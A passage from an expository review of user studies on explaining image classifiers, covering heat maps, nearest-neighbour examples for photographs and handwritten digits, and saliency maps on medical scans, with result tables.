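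The three similar pictures all came from the predicted category. If the classifier mistakes a bee eater for a lorikeet, all three show lorikeets, even if the training data contain bee eaters that the model represents as much more similar. A search of all the training data might have returned two bee eaters and a lorikeet, which would have revealed the mistake. Instead, the participant sees the lorikeets that the model represents as most similar to the bird and has to judge whether they look enough like it. Neither kind of search identifies the training pictures that shaped the prediction, which influence functions try to estimate.

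### How 320 people used the explanations

The classifier was ResNet-34, which correctly labels about 73% of photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. Many newer models are far more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues recruited participants through the crowdworking site Prolific and required only that English be their first language. Of the 320 people whose answers they kept, 161 judged labels for the full range of ImageNet categories, which are largely everyday objects and animals, and 159 judged labels for 120 breeds of dog. Most participants were presumably lay in machine learning. Those judging everyday objects knew the subject, but most of those judging dog breeds were lay in that subject too.

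Participants answered five practice questions with feedback and then 40 more, ten of which were easy ones used to exclude inattentive people. Every question showed the photograph, the label and the confidence score. One group saw only these, while each of the other groups also saw one kind of explanation. Before each question, everyone read a short definition of the predicted category and saw three random examples of it that the classifier had labelled correctly with high confidence. The experiment therefore compares pictures selected for their similarity with randomly selected ones. The definitions and examples also gave participants background that a patient who has never seen an X-ray of pneumonia would lack.

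The researchers used 450 photographs for each subject. The classifier was right about 150 and wrong about another 150. The remaining 150 were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had made tiny changes to the pixels, calculated to make the classifier go wrong. The table gives the average share of right answers across all three types.

| What participants saw besides the label | ImageNet objects (%) | Dog breeds (%) |
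|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Score and Grad-CAM map | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation map | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Score and map of the most prominent object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Score and three neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 |

The classifier was wrong about two thirds of the photographs, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. All the groups scored higher than that on ImageNet objects, but no group did on dogs.

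With ImageNet objects, people who saw neighbours did significantly better than those who saw Grad-CAM or the map of the most prominent object. The heat maps did not differ significantly from one another. Nguyen and colleagues report no significant advantage of neighbours over the confidence score alone, although the difference was about as large as that between neighbours and Grad-CAM. With dogs, people who saw neighbours or the Extremal Perturbation map did significantly worse than people who saw only the score. Grad-CAM had no measurable effect with either ImageNet objects or dogs.

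For the photographs without adversarial changes, the paper also reports separately how often people accepted right labels and rejected wrong ones:

| What participants saw | Objects: right labels accepted (%) | Objects: wrong labels rejected (%) | Dogs: right labels accepted (%) | Dogs: wrong labels rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 85.62 | 60.80 | 75.14 | 41.71 |
| Grad-CAM map | 89.14 | 59.38 | 77.85 | 39.47 |
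| Extremal Perturbation map | 86.67 | 60.31 | 79.03 | 32.48 |
| Map of the most prominent object | 83.77 | 60.42 | 71.17 | 46.18 |
| Three neighbours | 89.28 | 63.33 | 79.56 | 33.01 |

With everyday objects, people who saw neighbours judged the labels somewhat better in both columns. With dogs, they accepted more labels, both right and wrong. They showed overreliance by accepting 67% of the wrong labels, while people who saw only the score accepted 58%.

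It also explains an apparent contradiction. Classifiers are right much more often outside the laboratory than in this experiment, and about 71% of the dog photographs in the original collection are labelled correctly with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match those proportions. After reweighting, people who saw neighbours did best on dogs, with 82.88% right answers. This is slightly better than the 81.14% achieved by a rule that accepts every label with a confidence of at least 50%. People who saw only the confidence score, or the score and a heat map, did worse than the rule.

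The same display can rank near the bottom or at the top, depending on how often the classifier is wrong. A display that makes people more likely to accept labels raises their score when nearly all the labels are right. Whether that is a benefit depends on how much harm a mistake does. An owner who calls a malamute an Eskimo dog comes to no harm, but a patient who accepts a wrong diagnosis may be seriously harmed.

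For ImageNet objects, the same reweighting gave 80.79% for the best rule without people and 84.79% for people who saw only the score. Heat maps raised the score-only figure by up to four points, to 88.77%, and neighbours raised it by about four. Heat maps therefore helped on ordinary photographs of objects, and the neighbours' lead over them nearly disappeared. On adversarial photographs, neighbours still beat the score alone by about four points for objects, but the score alone worked best for dogs.

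Knowing how the explanations work did not obviously help either. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision, who had no special knowledge of the subjects pictured, such as birds or ladles. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%, and the six who used neighbours averaged 76.67%. Lay participants had scored 72.58% with Grad-CAM and 76.08% with neighbours. The expert groups are too small to show that expertise in machine learning makes people worse at reading heat maps, but the results give no sign that it makes them better.

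### A heat map made without the classifier

The map of the most prominent object is the most informative comparison in the experiment. It came from PoolNet, a separate network that draws a heat map over whatever stands out in a picture. PoolNet never receives the classifier's label, so its map would be the same whatever the classifier predicted and doesn't explain the prediction.

It helped people about as much as Grad-CAM did, with scores of 72.06% and 72.58% for ImageNet objects, and 61.67% and 60.56% for dogs. People who saw it also shared in the four-point gain that heat maps brought on ordinary photographs. If a map with no information about the model gives the same benefit, the benefit probably comes from pointing out the object, which helps in a cluttered picture. If Grad-CAM had been compared only with no map at all, the gain would have been attributed to insight into the model.

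The dog scores don't support the claim that Grad-CAM helps people tell right predictions from wrong ones. Averaged over equal numbers of right and wrong labels, they were 58.47% with Grad-CAM, 58.91% with PoolNet's map and 58.33% with no map. Similar scores don't imply equal effects, though. People who saw PoolNet's map rejected more labels than any other group, for both subjects. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to poor maps, some of which highlighted irrelevant areas, so participants may have noticed that something was wrong. With dogs, they caught more of the wrong labels than the Grad-CAM group did, but lost as much by rejecting right ones. PoolNet is also not entirely independent of the classifier, since it builds on a related network trained on the same photographs.

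Researchers often evaluate heat maps without any participants, by checking whether the hottest point falls on the object or how much the map overlaps a hand-drawn box around it. Nguyen and colleagues found that these scores correlated only weakly with whether people judged the label correctly. The correlation was at most 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet objects, and was close to zero for dogs. The tests also assume that a good explanation covers the object. PoolNet's maps are designed to do this, but a map that correctly showed a model relying on the background would fail.

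### Scrambling the model to test the map

PoolNet's map ignores the classifier by design, and some methods published as explanations turned out to nearly ignore it too, though unintentionally. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by destroying what a network had learned and checking whether its heat maps changed.

A network stores everything it has learned in its weights, the numbers it adjusts during training. Adebayo and colleagues took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back toward the input. After each step, they drew the heat map again and measured how similar it was to the original. If the map explains what the network learned, it should look less and less like the original as more weights are replaced.

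Grad-CAM maps and plain gradient maps did change. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network and produces detailed maps, but these stayed almost the same even when no trained weights were left. So did the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM maps by Guided Backpropagation maps.

In a second test the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on them. The network could memorise the training data but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten zero, as if the network had recognised it. Adebayo and colleagues compare the test to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanations stay the same, they cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

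It is hard to tell by looking at a heat map whether it reflects what the network has learned. With a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of the network, although the ranking of positive and negative scores was now unrelated to the original ranking. The outline comes from the picture, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heat maps. Someone who knows that the label is "bird" and sees a glowing outline of a bird will easily mistake the outline for a reason behind the prediction.

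This casts doubt on some early evidence that heat maps help untrained people. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 crowdworkers maps from two networks that gave the same correct answer, and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Both methods later failed the scrambling test. If their maps hardly depend on what a network has learned, the workers were probably responding to something else. The two networks had different architectures, which can affect the maps even when the weights do not, so one network's maps may have just looked better.

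*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the conclusion about Guided Backpropagation, arguing that features of the task can confound the test. On tasks designed to remove such confounding, Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. A failure may therefore reflect the pictures as well as the method.

Also, passing the test shows only that Grad-CAM's maps depend on the model's weights, not that they show the right pixels. Participants did not do measurably better with Grad-CAM's maps than with PoolNet's, which would fail the test completely because no change to the classifier can affect them.

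### Why neighbours helped with objects and hurt with dogs

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to what the neighbours looked like. When the classifier mistook a bee eater for a lorikeet, the three lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacked, so people could see the mistake. The contrast was even plainer when it mistook a horse cart for a grocery store. Neighbours also helped people accept correct labels for unusual pictures. An unusual ladle looked less suspicious next to other unusual ladles, and a half-hidden African hunting dog was easier to recognise next to clear photographs of the species.

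Dog breeds offer no such contrast. When the classifier mistook an Eskimo dog for a malamute or a collie for a Shetland sheepdog, the neighbours showed dogs that most people cannot tell from the one in the photograph. The search makes this worse because it picks the malamutes that look most like the Eskimo dog, so a better search produces more convincing evidence for the wrong answer.

The experiment measured the acceptance rates, but the reasons for them are conjecture. Nguyen and colleagues proposed these reasons after looking through photographs that one group had judged correctly and other groups had not. They did not vary how similar the categories were while keeping everything else constant, or ask participants what they had compared.

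They also suggest that most people lack the knowledge to identify dogs, but their data support this less than one might expect. Before each question, they asked participants whether they already knew the category. With neighbours, people got 56.35% right for breeds they said they knew and 57.75% for the others. For ImageNet objects, people scored higher with neighbours than with the confidence score alone, even in unfamiliar categories (74.32% against 69.89%). People may know of a breed without being able to recognise it, and these comparisons rest on few answers. Still, the results suggest that the resemblance between categories matters more than whether the reader has heard of them. If so, neighbours would be least useful for telling apart two diseases that look alike on a scan.

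Some of the answers marked wrong were not really mistakes. For photographs the classifier was unsure about, roughly 63% of the wrong answers people gave when shown neighbours involved debatable official labels. One photograph shows a large spider in its web. The classifier answered "spider" and the neighbours were very similar pictures, but participants who accepted that label were marked wrong because the official answer was "spider web".

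Neighbours from a single category may hide the alternatives, so *PCNN* (2023) tested showing the alternatives too, using the same accept-or-reject task. One group saw five neighbours from the predicted category, and another saw one neighbour from each of several categories that the model rated likely. Participants did not see confidence scores. The paper reports that neighbours from several likely categories improve people's accuracy on categories that are hard to tell apart. They let people compare categories, so someone looking at the Eskimo dog might see a malamute next to another Eskimo dog. They also name the most likely alternatives, which tells people something about the model's uncertainty that the earlier neighbours left out.

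### Predicting the classifier's answer

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) used forward simulation instead of error detection in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*. Participants saw a photograph and two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and guessed which one a "robot" would choose. The robot was a version of ResNet-50, a larger network related to the one above.

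Bayesian teaching chooses the examples in an explanation by their effect on a simulated learner. Here the learner sees two photographs from each category and classifies the new photograph. If F is how well the new photograph fits the two flagpole pictures and B is how well it fits the two barn pictures, the learner answers "flagpole" with probability F / (F + B). When the robot's answer is "flagpole", a set of four pictures with F = 0.9 and B = 0.1 scores 0.9, and the researchers counted any set above 0.8 as helpful. Other participants saw sets with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

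The heat maps came from a perturbation method. The researchers laid 1,000 random masks over a photograph, recorded the probability the network gave the category with each mask, and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that produced a high probability.

The experiment crossed the examples with the heat maps and with real or generic category names, making 15 versions of the task. The 631 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk with no expertise required, each judged 150 photographs, 100 of which the robot got wrong. Guessing at random would correctly predict half of the robot's answers, while someone who knew every right answer and assumed that the robot did too would predict only a third.

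| Predictions that matched the robot's answer (%) | No explanation | Names, helpful examples and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.83 | 55.04 |
| Robot right | 85.26 | 78.90 |
| Robot wrong | 32.54 | 43.98 |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the robot would answer as they would. Yang and colleagues call this belief projection. It was strongest for familiar categories. Explanations weakened it, so people predicted more of the robot's mistakes and fewer of its right answers.

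The improvement is real but small, and it depends on how often the robot fails. If the robot had been right four times out of five, the same rates would give about 75% without explanations and 72% with them. The explanations can also reveal the robot's answer, as Hase and Bansal had warned. The researchers selected helpful examples because they point a learner towards the robot's choice, so a participant could do well by picking the category whose examples look most like the photograph, without knowing anything about how the robot works.

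Heat maps helped people predict the robot's mistakes but made them worse at predicting its right answers. Examples made no significant difference overall. Helpful examples were better than the mixed sets when the robot was right, but not when it was wrong. Examples were most useful for unfamiliar categories.

This seems to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues, whose participants caught more of the classifier's mistakes about objects when shown neighbours, while no heat map improved on the score alone. The tasks differ in several ways, including the kind of map, but much of the conflict could be because Yang and colleagues named both possible answers. In their example, the photograph shows a barn with a weathervane on its roof, and the robot's answer is "flagpole". The heat map gives more weight to the weathervane than to the building, so a participant who has to choose between "barn" and "flagpole"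 can work out the robot's answer. The map is informative here because the evidence for each answer is in a different part of the photograph.

The same is true of a success that Selvaraju and colleagues report. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In their training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced set of photographs rose from 82% to 90%. They could recognise the fault because a face is in a different place from the clothes and equipment that the network should have used.

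When the possible labels are Eskimo dog and malamute, the evidence for either one is on the same dog, and Grad-CAM often highlighted the dog's whole face whether the label was right or wrong. The heat map for the patient with fluid in her lung has the same problem, since the red patch fits either diagnosis.

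## Handwritten digits explained by their nearest training cases

Neighbours helped people judge photographs of everyday objects but led them to accept more wrong labels for dogs. It is unclear from these results how much of the difference was due to what people already knew, because dogs and everyday objects differ in many other ways. Handwritten digits allow a closer comparison because researchers can keep the task and the kind of explanation the same while showing English speakers first a scrawled 6 and then a numeral from an Indian script that they can't read.

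Most of the experiments come from a group at University College Dublin. The group usually uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. Many networks classify these with over 99% accuracy, so participants generally saw a much larger share of errors than they would in ordinary use.

### How a twin system chooses its cases

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning*, paired a neural network that makes predictions with a nearest-neighbour search over the same training data that explains them. They call the pair a twin system. According to *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019), a group at a South Korean institute had divided the work in the same way around 1999. The group also saw that the result depends on how much weight the search gives each feature, and that the weights can be the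 same for every query or different for each one.

Kenny and Keane take their weights from the network's last layer. By that point the network has turned the image into a list of features, each with a number called its activation. To score a class, the network multiplies each feature's activation by that class's weight for the feature and adds up the products, usually with a constant. Each product is the feature's contribution to the score. The twin system finds training cases with similar contributions, whereas an ordinary search finds cases with similar activations.

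Suppose a network has two features and classifies a new digit as a 1. The digit's activations are 2 and 1, and the weights for the class "1" are 3 and 1. The search has two candidates, A and B, both 1s.

| | Activations | Distance from the new digit | Contributions | Distance from the new digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New digit | (2, 1) | | (6, 1) | |
| Candidate A | (2, 3) | 2 | (6, 3) | 2 |
| Candidate B | (1, 1) | 1 | (3, 1) | 3 |

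An ordinary search picks B, because its activations are only 1 away. The twin system picks A. B differs from the new digit in the first feature, which counts three times as much towards the answer "1", while A differs only in the second. If x and z are the activations of the two images and w the weights of the class, the distance is:

d = √ Σ wᵢ² (xᵢ − zᵢ)²

A feature with a weight of zero drops out entirely, however different the two images are in that respect.

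Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) say in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* that the search therefore finds cases that the network puts in the same class as the new one, and for similar reasons. Kenny and Keane tested several ways of weighting the features by checking whether the retrieved cases matched the network's predictions, and weighting by contributions did best. This is some evidence that the explanations are correct, but the search and the network can give the same answers for different reasons. Ford and Keane (2022) describe the neighbours in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* as having influenced the classification, but this search, like the one for photographs, measures only resemblance.

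Readers of the explanation don't see the weights. If the second feature responds to a horizontal stroke at the foot of the 1, candidate A has a much heavier stroke there than the new digit. A reader might think A is a poor match and wonder why the computer didn't choose B. So the neighbour that better reflects the model's calculation can be less convincing.

Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, tried to show which parts of a photograph match its nearest training cases. One of their methods finds the part of the photograph that counted most towards the prediction. It then searches the 50 nearest training photographs for the part that the network represents most similarly, ignoring parts that mattered little in those photographs, and draws boxes around both parts. When a network mistook a leopard for a cheetah, the boxes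 marked similar spots and body parts on the two animals. A second method, which uses irregular patches of the picture, explained why a network had called a zebra a fence. The patches showed blue background and grass, a spurious signal that people could easily miss if they saw only whole photographs of fences.

They tested the boxes on photographs from ImageNet. When a classification was ambiguous, highlighted parts gave people a better-calibrated sense of whether it was correct, but neighbours without highlighting did not. The digit experiments below all used whole images, so participants had to work out for themselves what the images had in common.

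### When people can read the digits

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments with 349 people in total. Participants judged a network's answers, and some also saw the nearest training cases, which came from a twin system. In both experiments, people who saw these cases judged the network's wrong answers to be less wrong.

Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, found the same in a series of controlled studies. The two publications probably share some experiments, so the later one isn't an independent confirmation. In the 2021 studies, neighbours affected only how people viewed the errors. Trust in the classifier fell as people saw more errors, and neighbours did not restore it. In the 2020 experiments, trust fell once the error rate rose above 4%.

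One possible reason is that neighbours make the program seem consistent. Keane and colleagues show a 6 that a network classified as a 1, next to its nearest neighbour, a 1 from the training data. Someone who sees the two together can tell that the network treated similar shapes alike, so the error seems less arbitrary.

The Dublin group tends to describe this as a benefit. Keane and colleagues write that explanations improve people's perceptions of incorrect items, and Ford and Keane write that they partly mitigate people's perception of errors. This view is defensible, because a participant who sees why the 6 became a 1 has learned something about the network and may expect it to fail on other thin, upright sixes. That would be the kind of understanding that forward simulation measures.

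But participants were rating whether the answer was correct, and knowing why the network mistook a 6 for a 1 doesn't make its answer any more correct. Someone who had only gained insight into the network should have found the error more understandable but still rated it as low as before. The higher rating therefore suggests that participants became somewhat worse at detecting errors. A third possibility is that some digits were so badly written that participants had reason to doubt their own reading, in which case a higher rating might be sensible.

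Ford and Keane point out that people still recognised the errors as errors. They had been reading numerals since childhood, so seeing the nearest training cases could hardly convince them otherwise.

### Predicting the classifier and judging the picture

Ratings of correctness can't show whether people come to understand the model better while getting worse at judging its answers. That requires measuring both in the same people, which Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) did in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, using photographs instead of digits. Their classifier sorted pictures by whether they were related to baseball, and most of the unrelated ones showed other sports.

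The 149 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two thirds had no experience with image classifiers, but most presumably knew what baseball looks like. For each picture, they said whether it was about baseball, predicted whether the classifier would label it as baseball, and then saw the classifier's label. The pictures came in three blocks of 20, and the classifier labelled 14 correctly in each block. One group saw single pictures throughout, while the other also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours in the second and third blocks.

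The search differed from a twin system's. The classifier represented each picture as 4,096 numbers. Glasgow and colleagues compressed these to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar pictures close together on a flat map, and took the four nearest pictures on the map. Neighbours could come from either category, and the researchers chose pictures whose neighbours often belonged to the other category.

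| | Predictions right out of 20, no neighbours | Predictions right out of 20, neighbours group | Own labels right, no neighbours | Own labels right, neighbours group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (nobody saw neighbours) | 12.0 | 12.3 | about 98% | 98.9% |
| Block 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 | about 98% | 92.4% |
| Block 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 | about 98% | 93.4% |

Neighbours improved people's predictions, and by the third block the difference was one and a half pictures out of 20. But a participant could have scored 14 without learning anything about the classifier, just by recognising baseball and always predicting that the classifier would be right. The group with neighbours barely beat that score, and the group without them scored below it.

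People did better when most of the neighbours belonged to the category that the classifier chose, and worse when few did. The neighbours may therefore have helped simply because people counted the baseball pictures among them, which is a reasonable way to guess the classifier's answer but requires no idea of what it responds to. Some participants did form such ideas. One who did well in the last block wrote that the field and the uniforms seemed to matter more than bats and gloves. The experiment doesn't show whether this participant was right.

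Meanwhile, people became worse at saying what the pictures actually showed. For one picture, 56% of those who saw neighbours gave the right label, compared with 99% of those who saw the picture alone. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the pictures somewhat as the machine did. They may be right, but participants might also have answered a slightly different question. Someone looking at a soccer match above four baseball pictures could take "about baseball in some way" to refer to the whole screen. Because participants were assigned to groups, the neighbours probably caused the drop, but they may not have changed what people perceived.

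People can therefore get better at predicting a model's output while getting worse at judging the subject matter themselves. This fits the digit experiments, where seeing the nearest training cases may have made the network's errors easier to understand but also made them seem less wrong. The second effect would matter more for a patient, who rarely needs to predict the software's output because she already has it.

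### When people cannot read the digits

Ford and Keane's 2022 study added numerals from Kannada, a script used in the Indian state of Karnataka. The 96 participants were native English speakers living in the United States, the United Kingdom or Ireland. Each judged 21 Arabic and 21 Kannada digits. For each script, the network had identified 12 digits correctly and 9 incorrectly. Because it was normally right about 96% of the time, the researchers had to train it repeatedly to collect enough errors. Before each set, participants saw an average image of every numeral with its name. Each digit then appeared with the network's answer and three nearest training cases from a twin system.

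| | Arabic digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of right answers (1 to 5) | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Rating of wrong answers (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Right answers recognised as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong answers recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of neighbours, right answers (1 to 5) | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of neighbours, wrong answers (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The average rating of the wrong Kannada answers is slightly above the middle of the scale, so people leaned towards accepting them. To compute the percentages, Ford and Keane counted a 4 or 5 as accepting the answer and a 1 or 2 as rejecting it. They seem to have left out ratings of 3, since their totals are smaller than the number of ratings that 96 people would have given. If so, people accepted the wrong Kannada answers in 57% of the cases where they gave a rating other than 3.

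Participants spent about 15 seconds on a wrong answer whether the digit was Arabic or Kannada, though they caught far fewer of the Kannada errors. They still found the nearest training cases fairly helpful when the answer was wrong. Ford and Keane suggest that people may call an explanation helpful simply because the answer is easy to confirm, which would explain why these cases got the highest ratings when the model had read an Arabic digit correctly.

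A reader of English knows that a 2 can have a loop at the bottom or not, but that a closed loop at the top turns it into an 8. Someone who sees Kannada for the first time can compare shapes, but doesn't know which differences change the numeral and which are just handwriting. The three nearest training cases don't show this, because they are all examples of the predicted numeral.

One weakness of the comparison is that Kannada numerals might be harder to tell apart than Arabic ones, even though Ford and Keane matched the two sets on how similar each image was to the average image of its class. They tested nobody who reads Kannada. If such readers had caught as many Kannada errors as Arabic ones, lack of expertise would be the most plausible explanation for the results.

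Ford and Keane also conclude that the explanations didn't improve people's ability to identify errors in the unfamiliar script. Their experiment can't show this, because everyone saw neighbours. People might have caught 30% of the errors without them, or 60%. The experiment with photographs of dogs provides better evidence because it included a group without explanations.

### Showing typical cases instead of close ones

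When a network misclassifies a Kannada numeral, the nearest training cases are the examples that make the wrong answer most convincing, as with dog breeds. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) instead tests showing people typical examples of the predicted numeral. If the network is wrong, the new digit should look out of place among them.

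Their method decides what is typical in six steps:

1. Use LIME to find the patches of each training image that counted most towards the network's prediction.
2. For each class, combine the results for 1,000 images and keep the patches that recur in much the same place.
3. Neutralise each of these patches in images of that class and measure how much the network's confidence changes. Drop the patches that make little difference.
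4. Sort the remaining patches into seven groups by shape, keep the most important patch in each group, and remove near-duplicates.
5. Build a prototype of the class by taking the median value of each pixel over all its training images.
6. Compare the training images of the predicted class with the prototype, looking only at the selected patches, and show the three that differ from it least.

The difference in the last step is a sum of squares. If N is a training image, P the prototype and M a selected patch, then:

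difference = Σ over patches M of Σ over pixels in M of (N − P)²

Suppose there is one patch of two pixels, where the prototype has values of 0.9 and 0.1. A training image with values of 0.8 and 0.1 differs by 0.1² = 0.01. Another with 0.4 and 0.6 differs by 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so the method selects the first image.

The digit being classified doesn't appear in this formula and matters only because the network's answer determines the class. Ford and Keane describe the method in one place as ranking all training images of the class, and in another as reordering the ones near the new digit. If it ranks all of them, every digit that the network reads as a 4 gets the same three examples, whether it is a neat 4, a scrawled 4 or a misread 7. The examples then don't explain why the network gave this answer to this digit. They are closer to a textbook illustration, although the network did help to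 choose which parts of the numeral should look typical.

The 98 participants were again native English speakers recruited through Prolific. They saw examples of the Kannada numerals before they started, then judged 36 digits from six classes that the network often confused. Half of the network's answers were wrong. One group saw ordinary twin-system neighbours and the other saw typical examples.

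| | Ordinary neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong answers (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right answers (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Answers judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Answers judged incorrectly | 21% | 17% |
| Seconds per digit | 15.68 | 12.93 |

People who saw typical examples rated wrong answers lower than the other group did, but rated right answers almost the same. This is better than if they had become more suspicious of every answer, which would have lowered both ratings. They were also faster and modestly more accurate, by about two digits out of 36. Participants didn't find the typical examples more helpful than ordinary neighbours. They also didn't trust the system more, which Ford and Keane think may be a good thing, because people who can't read the script have little reason to.

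Typical examples could lead people to reject a correct answer when the case is unusual. A standard ladle would have done little to reassure people about the odd-looking one among the photographs. The average rating of correct answers shows no such harm for Kannada digits, but an average can hide a few correct answers that people wrongly rejected. Digits are neat, centred and fairly uniform, so the median of many images still looks like a numeral, whereas the median of many ladle photographs would be a blur. Disease varies more than handwriting, so anyone designing a search for similar past scans in a clinic would have to weigh typical cases against close ones more carefully.

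The 2025 experiment, like the 2022 one, had no group without explanations. It shows that typical examples expose errors better than ordinary neighbours do, but not that they work better than giving no explanation. If people without explanations would have rated the wrong answers 2.4, both kinds of example made errors harder to see, though typical examples did so to a lesser degree. If they would have rated them 3.0, both kinds helped. The first possibility is serious because ordinary neighbours raised the ratings of errors with Arabic digits, where there was a comparison group. Nobody knows how large that increase would be for people who can't read the script.

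The study also didn't test showing only the average image of the predicted numeral next to the digit. Participants had seen examples of the numerals at the start, but had to remember them while they worked. The typical examples put that information back on the screen, which alone might explain the improvement. A reference picture might produce the same improvement without any explanation method, much as PoolNet's map matched Grad-CAM on photographs.

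## Heat maps on medical images

For most patients, a chest X-ray is at least as hard to read as Kannada numerals are for readers of English.

### From the X-ray to the red patch

In the earlier example, a classifier labelled a patient's X-ray "pneumonia" with a confidence score of 0.92, although she has heart failure and the white area in her lung is fluid. The software shrinks the image to a fixed size, such as 512 by 512 pixels, and the network turns it into two numbers, 0.92 for pneumonia and 0.08 for no pneumonia. A separate method, often Grad-CAM, then computes a heat map for the pneumonia score.

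Most software also rescales the scores on each film so that the highest one appears bright red. Red therefore marks whatever counted most on that film, even if nothing counted for much, and equally red patches on two films can represent very different amounts of evidence.

If the method worked, the map shows the patient where the evidence for "pneumonia" was, but not what it was or whether the diagnosis is right. Pneumonia usually appears on an X-ray as opacity, a cloudy whiteness in areas that are dark in a healthy lung. A heat map therefore highlights much the same areas whether the model found cloudiness or the lack of it, as Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) point out in *GANterfactual*.

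Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* explains that physicians can use heat maps to see whether a model focuses on the areas they would look at or on irrelevant spots. To use the maps this way, a reader has to know which areas of the image are relevant.

### How well the maps locate disease

Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, had radiologists outline ten conditions on chest X-rays and compared the outlines with heat maps from seven methods. One of their two measures was intersection over union:

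overlap score = area inside both the map and the outline / area inside either one

Suppose the outline covers 100 pixels, the hot part of the map covers 200, and they share 60. Together they cover 240 pixels, so the score is 60 / 240 = 0.25. A perfect match scores 1. The second measure, the hit rate, is more lenient and doesn't require a map to cover the whole diseased area.

Radiologists don't draw identical outlines, so Saporta and colleagues used radiologists' performance at locating disease as the benchmark. Grad-CAM generally located disease better than the other six methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for conditions that were small or had complex shapes. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may be one reason, since a small nodule could fit inside a single cell.

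Grad-CAM also located disease better when the model was more confident. Its maps are therefore least reliable for uncertain predictions, the ones a reader would most want to check.

Other studies report much better agreement. Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, had two dermatologists score 100 pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer, for asymmetry, irregular borders and uneven colour. They then scored the heat maps for the same three features. Grad-CAM's heat maps agreed fully or partly with the clinical scores in 93.6% of cases, and LIME's in 89.8%.

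However, the design favoured agreement. A first network had isolated each lesion from the rest of its picture, so the classifier's input contained little else for the maps to highlight. The researchers also used only melanomas that the classifier had classified correctly, so their figures don't show what the maps look like when it is wrong.

### A map on the lesion and a map that is true of the model

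When a heat map misses the disease, the map may misrepresent the model, or it may correctly show that the model looked in the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which, so their result does not prove that the maps misrepresent the model.

Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) add in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* that radiologists and models draw on different knowledge, so a correct map may not match a radiologist's outline. A match also doesn't prove that the map is correct, since a method that favours bright areas can highlight a tumour just because it is bright.

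Researchers can test a map against the model itself with a deletion test. They remove patches from the image one step at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest, and record the model's confidence after each step. If the map is correct, confidence should fall quickly. The score is the area under the confidence curve, roughly the average confidence across all steps, so lower is better.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran this test on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches in four ways. Three of them painted over the patch with a fixed value. The fourth, attention masking, left the image alone and made the network calculate as if the patch weren't there. Here are their results for three of the methods, along with patches removed in random order:

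| Order of removal | Painted black | Painted in the scan's darkest value | Painted white | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

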